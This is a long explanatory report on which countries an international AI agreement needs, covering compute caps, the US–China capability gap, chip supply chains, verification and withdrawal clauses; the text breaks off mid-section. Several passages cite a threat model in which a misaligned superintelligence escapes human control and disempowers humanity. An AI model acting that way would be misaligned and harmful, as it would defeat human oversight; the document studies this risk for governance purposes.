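# Which countries must join for a global AI agreement to hold

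## What it means for an AI agreement to hold, and which states are in question

An artificial intelligence (AI) agreement is any arrangement in which states accept common limits, tests or reporting duties for advanced AI. It may be legally binding or voluntary. Governments have issued shared AI texts since at least 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles. The G7, the Council of Europe and the United Nations have since produced their own. However, Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the most important of these efforts have only a handful of steady participants.

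An AI agreement holds if its members keep to it and no outsider can defeat its purpose, for example by building what the members agreed not to build. A state that could join but doesn't is a holdout. A few holdouts could do a great deal to undermine an agreement, but most could do little, because they have neither the chips nor the engineers to build advanced AI and control nothing that other builders need.

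### Frontier AI, compute and verification

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawmakers who want a fixed threshold usually base it on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute is commonly measured by the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the frontier at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

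Training compute is a rough proxy for how dangerous a model is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 by researchers and campaigners and found that most would regulate by training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Compute is also a physical resource with a concentrated supply chain, so governments can detect, count and withhold it. But the link between compute and capability is only an observed pattern. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a threshold becomes outdated unless it is lowered. Some researchers want revisions every couple of months, which would be very fast for a treaty.

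Verification is how members check that others keep to the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a cheating state would spend billions of dollars on a covert AI project and potentially billions more on fooling the inspectors. Rivals care about verification because a state that held back alone would be weaker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI at all if they cannot trust others to do the same.

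Some agreements have no way to check compliance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this point, according to the Voice of America report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. So neither the two parties nor other governments have a text to measure conduct against.

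Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. But since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so an American "super intelligence" agreement may concern ordinary AI systems.

### Three kinds of agreement

Proposals differ so much in what they ask of states that no single list of necessary members fits them all.

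A channel for reporting incidents requires the least of the states that join. During Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two countries agreed to create one, along with a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists this seventh of eight items. Yeni Safak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026) reports the White House's version, which includes the same channel and dialogue under the name "super intelligence". The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report.

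It is still unclear what information the channel would carry. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, citing Reuters, described possible warnings about rogue AI systems anywhere in the world and about any action by an autonomous system that the other side might mistake for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

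No state gives up any AI under such an arrangement, so a state gains nothing by staying out. The arrangement needs the states that might misread each other's accidents. Two governments can accomplish a lot on their own, since either can warn the other about a runaway system in a third country.

Common testing standards require more expertise but hardly more sacrifice. The main example is a network of government testing bodies that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which coordinates the network, presents the new name as a sign of renewed focus on the science of measurement. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United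 Kingdom and the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists the same ten.

China and India are both absent from the network. Their absence matters less than it would for a ban, because a sound testing method works equally well for a government that didn't help write it. The United States and China also plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which summarises a report in The Hindu. China may therefore end up using some of the same methods without joining the network.

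However, tests alone do not stop anyone. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its own findings. Outside the EU, none of those jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

Members give something up when they agree to cap or halt development, and an outsider can take advantage of their restraint. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed vary a lot in strictness, with regulation starting anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some would ban training above a certain level, while others would reserve it for an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues prefer a treaty that requires rigorous oversight above a threshold and allows a network of safety institutes to pause a project.

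Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and drafted the text of a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and consider a halt the only acceptable response to the risk that superintelligence would escape human control. Under their draft:

- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
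- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- No one may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

The same paper gives loose estimates, from late 2025, of how quickly developers outside a halt would catch up. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but enforced nothing on others, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates measure the time to reach the existing frontier, not superintelligence. They suggest that a halt with too few members would only delay development, and that the length of the delay would depend on which state outside the halt is best equipped.

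### The candidate states

| State or group | Why it comes into question |
|---|---|
| G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States | Rich democracies that already negotiate AI texts together; the group includes the United States, the leading developer |
| China | The other main home of frontier developers |
| India | A very large market that has stayed out of China's AI organisation and signed a US-led declaration |
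| Chip-supplying states: the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | Their companies make advanced chips or the equipment for making them |
| Other middle powers, such as Australia, Brazil, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | Markets, money or diplomatic standing that could sway how others govern AI |

Japan appears in two of the rows, and the G7 row groups the United States with six countries in a very different position. Taiwan also raises a legal difficulty, since most governments do not recognise it as a state. Schwab and colleagues avoid this problem by using the term "jurisdictions" and counting Taiwan as a legal order that makes and enforces its own AI rules. A treaty would need to do something similar.

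In July 2026, The Week's opinion piece *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) warned that India risked isolation by not joining the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body China had set up in Shanghai with 29 participating countries. In November, India signed a declaration on secure AI supply chains with the United States and eight other countries, according to The Free Press Journal's *India Enters 10-Nation AI Security Alliance Led By US* (2026). The declaration covers chips, minerals and infrastructure, so it shows which partners India will work with on supply but gives little indication of whether India would accept limits on AI itself.

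Scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some define it by wealth and military strength, others by regional influence, behaviour in international bodies or how a state describes itself. Writers on AI have usually meant the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. In an August 2026 study, Schwab and colleagues instead define an "AI middle-power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model when it is created, but whose market, regional influence or body of rules gives it leverage over how companies deploy the model. Their twenty jurisdictions include India, Taiwan, Brazil, Kenya and five of the G7. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though with less compute than California's threshold for frontier models.

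This definition suits a study of domestic regulation but is awkward for choosing the members of a treaty. A country would drop out of the category once one of its companies trained a large enough model, which is just when other states would most want it in the treaty. The emphasis on deployment also overlooks power over supply, and the Netherlands appears among the twenty only as part of the EU. A better definition for deciding membership is any state other than the United States and China with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to affect how AI is governed. This is vague, since nobody has fixed how much is "enough". It makes India, the chip suppliers and six of the G7 all middle powers, and being a middle power is not enough to establish that an agreement needs a particular state.

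### Three tests of whether a state is needed

A state meets the capability test if it could, acting alone outside the agreement, build the AI that the agreement restricts. It meets the leverage test if it controls something that outsiders need to build such AI, and the influence test if its joining or refusing would change whether other states join.

Suppose a country called Orsa has four million people and one small data centre. A single company there makes a coating that every advanced chip factory in the world has to buy, and a competitor would need years to copy it. Orsa has no AI developer and could not train a frontier model, so it fails the capability test. It passes the leverage test, because a holdout that cannot get the coating cannot get new chips. It fails the influence test, because no other government looks to Orsa when making decisions. The members of a halt would gain almost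 nothing from Orsa's promise not to build superintelligence, but they would badly want it to restrict coating exports to holdouts. A side agreement might secure those restrictions without Orsa joining the halt.

Which states pass the capability test depends on how much training compute the agreement allows. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would not meet California's definition of frontier AI, but it would use ten times the compute allowed by the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues. They note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is also over their limit. With a lower cap, more states could break the agreement from outside it. France and Canada, for example, might not count as hosts of frontier developers but still pass the capability test for a strict halt.

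Leverage is easier to observe than influence, because trade leaves records, while assessing influence mostly means forecasting how other governments will behave. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition including both the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, given their weight and their lead in AI. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement, and they present it as one. A country can also influence others by refusing to join. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported. A government that might have accepted limits has less reason to do so while the leading developer rejects them.

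### The smallest coalition, every state, and a count of signatures

The minimum effective coalition is the smallest set of states whose joint membership lets an agreement hold. Universal membership means that every state joins. The number of states that sign a treaty is a separate measure and can be very misleading. If 150 states signed a cap on training and none of them could train a frontier model, the cap would restrict nobody. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing may need no other members. It does not count as multilateral under the classic definition that Natorski uses, which requires three or more states and general principles of conduct.

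Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to all countries, but under their plan it could do so without every country signing. The plan begins with the United States and China, which would form an executive council that could later admit other powerful states or states with particular leverage over AI development. The wider coalition would take in as many countries as possible. Members would offer reluctant states security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, or press them with sanctions. Scher and colleagues believe such a coalition could bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work enough to remove the threat.

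Their belief holds only if the coalition is very worried about superintelligence. They accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen a year later give little sign of it.

Members beyond the minimum can still be useful. In the same draft, member states' intelligence and law-enforcement agencies locate AI chips using power consumption, supply-chain records, inspections and whistleblowers. Someone could hide a data centre in a warehouse in a country with no AI industry, and that country's police are better placed to look inside than anyone else's.

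## States that could defeat an agreement from outside: the United States, China and the next in line

### The United States and China by the newest figures

The United States passes the capability test more easily than any other country. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score, and every model to lead on that score since 2023 has come from the United States, though Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models as both American and British.

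Most of the hardware is in the United States too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data on more than 500 machines and found about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. Britain, Germany and Japan had marginal shares. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports a later estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China for training AI. The two estimates measure different things, so they don't show that the American lead tripled.

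American companies and investors also outspend their Chinese counterparts. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), though Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. Goldman Sachs projected 2026 capital spending of about $764 billion by the big American cloud companies and $102 billion by China's major players.

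Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $6.4 billion. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Ben Cottier put the site's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. China is short of chips rather than electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the report, adds that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's and that Epoch AI does not expect the gap to close this decade.

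Horinger, one of China's biggest facilities, is now about as large as the world's largest AI site was in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders, which puts it two years behind. But China doesn't need a site as large as Colossus 2 to train a frontier-scale model. If Horinger ran at 40% of its rated 8-bit speed, it could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 90 days. That matches Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, a leading American model of 2025, and is five times California's threshold for frontier AI.

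### How many months separate them

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. The Institute for Progress put the gap at six and a half months in the autumn. The latest estimate, in the late-November Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests the gap could grow to nine months.

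The gap is much smaller in the well-known Arena rankings, where Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead (The Next Web, 2026). Arena scores come from people's choices between two models' answers, which are a poor guide to whether a model can do research or break into a network.

The estimates in months all measure how long ago American models performed as well as the best Chinese models do now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this gap from the time the trailing country will need to reach the leader's present level, which is a forecast and depends on chips, talent and much else. The forecast is the relevant figure for a halt. The six months that Scher and colleagues give for an American pause seems to be a backward-looking gap used as a forecast.

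Six months may now be too short, because a US rule in force since 19 November restricts the supply of large amounts of computing power from overseas data centres to Chinese companies. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot, who said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it loses all access to this computing power.

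China's position depends heavily on the United States. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027, and China's shortage of compute would by itself put it about 13 months behind. Chinese developers make up much of the difference through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute, estimates that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

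China could probably reach the frontier "acting alone", but more slowly. ServerNews puts China's total compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, of which Chinese companies rent about one million abroad. The remaining 3.6 million would fill 44 sites the size of Horinger, and export controls cannot remove them. They are spread over many owners, but the government could gather enough of them for a single large training run if it wanted to.

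### The argument that both are indispensable

The case for treating the two countries as necessary members has three premises:

1. The United States and China can each reach the frontier without the other's consent.
2. If the leader halts and the other does not, the other catches up and then goes on.
3. One reckless project anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe.

If all three are true, an agreement without either country cannot hold. It can only buy time.

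The figures above support the claim that each can reach the frontier alone, though China would be slower without American chips and models.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian objects that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, so this argument can justify putting off a slowdown forever. Qian also thinks Americans overrate China's advantages. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, and China's plentiful electricity is of little use without advanced chips.

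These are good reasons to think a slowdown of a few months would be safe. They apply much less to a halt that might last decades, because a follower with millions of chips would have time to catch up. Distillation would help it reach the level at which the Americans stopped but no further, since there would be no stronger model to copy. After that, it would have to advance through its own research, using its smaller stock of chips.

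Whether an agreement can tolerate gaps depends mainly on whether a single reckless project could defeat it. Scher and colleagues believe that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, could permanently disempower humanity wherever it was built. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Someone more worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks or accidents can reject the claim about a single project. Cutting the number of careless developers from ten to two would remove much of the risk from those dangers, so an agreement with gaps would be worth having. The two largest developers would still be the most valuable members, but the agreement could survive without a smaller one.

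### A treaty run by two governments

The November 2025 draft agreement for a halt from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) follows from these premises. Scher and colleagues start its Executive Council with only the United States and China, partly because the rules can adapt faster when fewer governments must approve a change. The draft also supports each government's own efforts to check on the other, since neither would trust an inspectorate alone.

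Adaptability matters because the compute limits are partly guesswork. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues set the ban low, at 10²⁴ operations, and allow later revision. At 40% of rated 8-bit speed, the 16 H100s that anyone may keep unmonitored would take about two and a half years to reach that threshold, while Horinger would take a little over four hours.

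But roughly 150 H100s could also reach the cap in 100 days, and at the draft's 2025 prices they would cost less than $5 million, which dozens of states could afford. The capability test therefore hardly narrows the list if this cap is the threshold. A state that crossed the cap would still be far from building superintelligence, and most states that could cross it would pose no serious danger for years. Yet nearly every state with a data centre would have to obey rules that two governments set.

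### Who comes third, and how soon

Scher and colleagues do not say which country would catch up first if only the United States and China stopped, but France is a plausible candidate. Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral AI released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That put Mistral less than seven months behind a strong American model, although the margin of error on its score is wide and American spending has risen enormously since.

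Britain has the researchers for a national AI project. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and a British government that wanted such a project would have to obtain its own chips.

Britain, France, South Korea, the richer Gulf states, India and Russia could afford a site like Horinger. Horinger's buildings took about two years on average from the start of the shell to near-full operation, while the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months. Adding three months of training gives a range of seven to 27 months from the start of construction to the end of a run the size of Grok 4's. This rough estimate assumes that someone sells the state the chips and that it already has a capable team.

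Ranking the six within that range is a matter of judgement. Britain and France would probably be quickest because they have experienced teams and good relations with the chip suppliers. South Korea has its own model developers and makes memory for AI chips. The Gulf states can pay for many such sites, but they depend on American export licences and foreign engineers. India has plenty of engineers but much less compute. Russia would probably be slowest because of Western sanctions on advanced chips.

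The number of chips in a country's data centres can also be a poor guide to how much AI the country itself develops. The Chinese company ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway, according to 80,000 Hours, and most of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is in Southeast Asia, mainly Malaysia and Singapore. A list of states by installed chips would rank these host countries too high as developers, but they still matter because foreign companies can train models there.

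### Finke's four months

A capable outsider also affects how long members can safely stay bound. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines this for an agreement between China and the members of NATO, which would include Britain and France but not South Korea, the Gulf states, India or Russia. Finke expects members to press such outsiders to join and thinks a likely outcome is that every state able to host frontier development signs, but assumes they stay out to test whether the agreement would still hold.

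In the scenario, members cap the compute for a training run at roughly what one American data centre now contributes to a frontier run. An outsider that was far behind acquires enough chips for a run at the cap and starts building a data centre. Members must be able to exceed the cap before the outsider is ready, or they could lose their lead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took about four months. Finke therefore recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

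Finke states the two assumptions behind the recommendation: members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in compute, and construction times stay as they are. The first looks too pessimistic for a new site. Epoch AI dated the land clearing at Horinger to October 2023, about 20 months before the first building began operating, and governments have better satellites than a research group does. Once the building is finished, the outsider still has to train a model, which gives members some extra weeks or months.

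However, the time it takes to build a data centre doesn't protect the agreement against an outsider that rents chips in an existing one. It also offers little protection under a cap as low as MIRI's, since 150 chips don't need a new building. Finke notes that build times could shrink if the agreement restricts smaller facilities.

If any member can leave on only four months' notice, every other member has to plan for that, and each capable state outside the agreement gives members a continuing reason to leave. Omitting the exit clause would not fully solve this, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances in narrow cases. Finke thinks one likely case is a non-member gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the members have. The best protection against withdrawal may be to include the third and fourth most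 capable states from the start.

### Whether two states are enough

Even if the United States and China both joined and complied, other states could still use models that the two countries' companies had already released. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, meaning anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in hacking ability is somewhat larger. Britain's AI Security Institute measured it at four to seven months, and Barry puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

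A state outside the agreement would therefore start about half a year behind the frontier without having trained anything. Nobody can recall the released model files, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Running the models is harder than downloading them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A two-state agreement would stop most new open-weight releases, since Chinese companies lead in open weights. It would not affect existing models, which other developers could keep improving.

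Rented compute is a more immediate gap. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with the result. Engineers from any other country could do the same. Malaysia and Singapore would both be outside Finke's coalition, so the members would need either their cooperation or some control over the chips. The new US rule is an attempt at such control, but it targets companies from China and certain other jurisdictions, which might not include a country that refuses to join.

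Copying and theft shorten the path further. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months, and the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models, as much as having four times as many chips would. China rejects the accusations of malicious distillation. Stealing a model's files would close the whole gap at once. How much this matters depends on when the halt begins. Scher and colleagues want it to begin before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because after that the members would have to police the use of models as well as their training. The agreement would then need to include any state that could steal such a model and find enough chips to run it.

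Cheaper training poses the most lasting problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Applied to a cluster the size of Horinger, with chip prices held constant, the trend looks like this:

| Years of progress | H100-equivalents for the same result | Cost at Horinger's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81,000 | $6.4 billion |
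| 1 | 27,000 | $2.1 billion |
| 2 | 9,000 | $710 million |
| 3 | 3,000 | $240 million |
| 5 | about 330 | $26 million |

At the start, perhaps a dozen or two governments could pay for such a project. After five years almost any government could, and so could many companies and some criminal groups. An agreement would need more states every year even if no country bought another chip. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is credited with a 7.2-fold saving by itself, or about two years of progress at the usual rate.

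A halt might slow this trend, because developers test many new methods on large clusters that the agreement would restrict. Rather than rely on that, Scher and colleagues would ban the research itself, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Some of those people work in London, Paris, Toronto and Bangalore, and others could move there. The United States and China could forbid the research at home, but they would need the British, French, Canadian and Indian governments to enforce the ban in those cities.

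## States that control what AI developers need: the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

A researcher who leaves a member country to escape a ban still needs chips, and only a few companies in a few countries can make good ones. The governments of those countries therefore have leverage, even if their countries develop little AI.

### From design to data centre

American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with as much combined computing power as 23 million H100s. Nvidia sends its designs to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost all the processors in a couple of plants, according to an essay by MIRI's governance team.

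TSMC needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines. ASML also has 98.7% of the market for the next best kind, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Germany also passes the leverage test, because ASML buys optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, two German companies that the Romanian report *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* (Digi24) lists among ASML's suppliers.

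Each processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung dominate this market along with Micron of the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia takes about 52% of the world's HBM.

Japan's leverage is spread over many products. Its companies lead in the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography, Tokyo Electron makes etching and deposition tools, and DISCO makes machines that grind wafers thin and cut them up. Japan hasn't used all of this leverage. Epoch AI notes that export controls cover an American company's tools for etching the vertical connections in stacked chips, but not Tokyo Electron's. Japan could probably also delay China's first domestic immersion lithography machines, which contain critical Japanese components, according to bin.ua's Ukrainian report *Конкурент ASML*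 (2026).

China has leverage in the other direction because it refines most of the world's rare earths and nearly all of its gallium, which go into magnets and electronics throughout the supply chain. When China began requiring export licences for several rare earths in April 2025, some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines within two months. Later that year, Trump suspended for a year a rule extending export controls to affiliates of listed Chinese companies (recounted in *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X), and China suspended its newest rare-earth controls. Other countries can build refineries, which is one aim of the US-led Pax Silica grouping, but that takes years. China could withhold minerals from an agreement's members if it stayed out, or help members withhold them from holdouts if it joined.

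### How quickly denial works

Denying a country chips stops new supply at once, but the country keeps every chip it already owns. MIRI argues in an essay that this stock would dwindle as chips break and become obsolete. Chips do break, but obsolescence matters mainly when others keep advancing, which a halt would prevent. Better algorithms also make up for lost chips. If a tenth of a country's chips failed each year while the compute needed for a given result fell to a third, the surviving chips could do 2.7 times as much as the year before. A ban on research into better algorithms would slow these gains, but only where governments enforced it.

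Buyers also stockpile when they see controls coming. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, just before American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026, so the stockpile weakened the ban for roughly two years. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology site IO+, reports that Chinese chipmakers also bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. Countries often negotiate treaties for years, which would give a future holdout plenty of time to stockpile.

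Withholding maintenance would apply pressure faster than blocking new sales. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese memory makers own enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that yields (the share of usable chips on a wafer) would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's servicing. But a lithography veteran quoted in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) expects that Chinese engineers would then take the machines apart and learn to copy them, with help from ASML's former local staff.

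### What China has managed to replace

Huawei's chip production is the best evidence of how well a determined country can manage without the usual suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, about a third of them with foreign memory.

| Huawei chips in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese |
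| 430,000 | Korean HBM stockpiled before the controls, which lasted longer because of smuggling in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Together, these have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output might stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI also modeled a very optimistic case for 2030, in which China's HBM capacity grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, still less than Nvidia's expected output in 2026.

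Measuring chip output as a percentage of Nvidia's is useful for a race, but absolute numbers matter more in a halt, because Nvidia's American customers would have stopped training larger models. Huawei's 2026 output would fill almost eleven sites the size of its Horinger data centre, and one Horinger can train a model above California's frontier threshold. Even counting only the chips with Chinese HBM, the total is roughly 115,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger holds. Denying China supplies therefore slows it down a great deal but leaves it able to break a halt, so no combination of supplier states can substitute for China's own membership.

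Chinese developers are also learning to use the chips. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950, and Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reports that the system already handles large-scale user traffic. According to DeepSeek's own figures, in HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*, an Ascend chip produced 138 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user and brought in 118 yuan an hour. An unnamed competing chip, which the industry takes to be an Nvidia Blackwell, produced 239 tokens a second and brought in 318 yuan an hour.

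That is a 2.7-fold gap in earnings per chip, much smaller than the almost sevenfold gap in raw arithmetic between Huawei's chip and Nvidia's B300. Serving a finished model depends heavily on how fast memory can deliver data, and Nvidia's memory is only about twice as fast as Huawei's. Training depends more on arithmetic and mature software, so DeepSeek's result is weaker evidence about training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek earlier tried to train a model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

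Huawei has since pretrained a 505-billion-parameter model entirely on its own Ascend 910B chips, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* describes how a Huawei-led team did the later stages of training for those models on at least 1,000 910Cs. This shows that Chinese developers can train without Nvidia, but it is weaker evidence that they can train without foreign factories, because a teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company in 2024.

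Lithography is where China is furthest from replacing its suppliers. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, began mass-producing immersion DUV machines in July 2026, with about five planned for the year and 20 for 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). ASML ships about 130 a year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would reach commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. Five machines that still need testing are not commercial scale, so they don't refute the forecast, though some commentators said they did. The group's method may still be too pessimistic. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history as a guide, but a follower with old ASML machines to take apart could progress faster than ASML did.

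China also has a prototype EUV machine, which generates the right light but has not made a working chip. According to Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The mirrors are a particular obstacle because Chinese institutes can't yet match Zeiss's precision.

Until then, Chinese factories make advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times with DUV machines. Hindustan Times puts their yield at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, and argues that further bans would do more to speed up Chinese toolmakers than to stop Chinese AI. The paper cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from less than 10% in 2021 to more than 25% now. But Xi had made self-sufficiency a priority anyway, so it is hard to say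 how much of the rise the bans caused. Selling chips to China can also quickly undo years of restrictions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Smuggling matters less when countries are racing to develop AI than when they have agreed to halt. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers provide. That would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Under a halt, however, about 150 H100s would be enough to break MIRI's cap, and nobody has shown that border controls can stop a shipment that small.

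### The US rule on rented chips

Export controls on chips normally apply only up to the point of sale. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended them to the use of chips already installed abroad. American rules had long stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but had left unclear whether they could rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, largely to serve customers in China.

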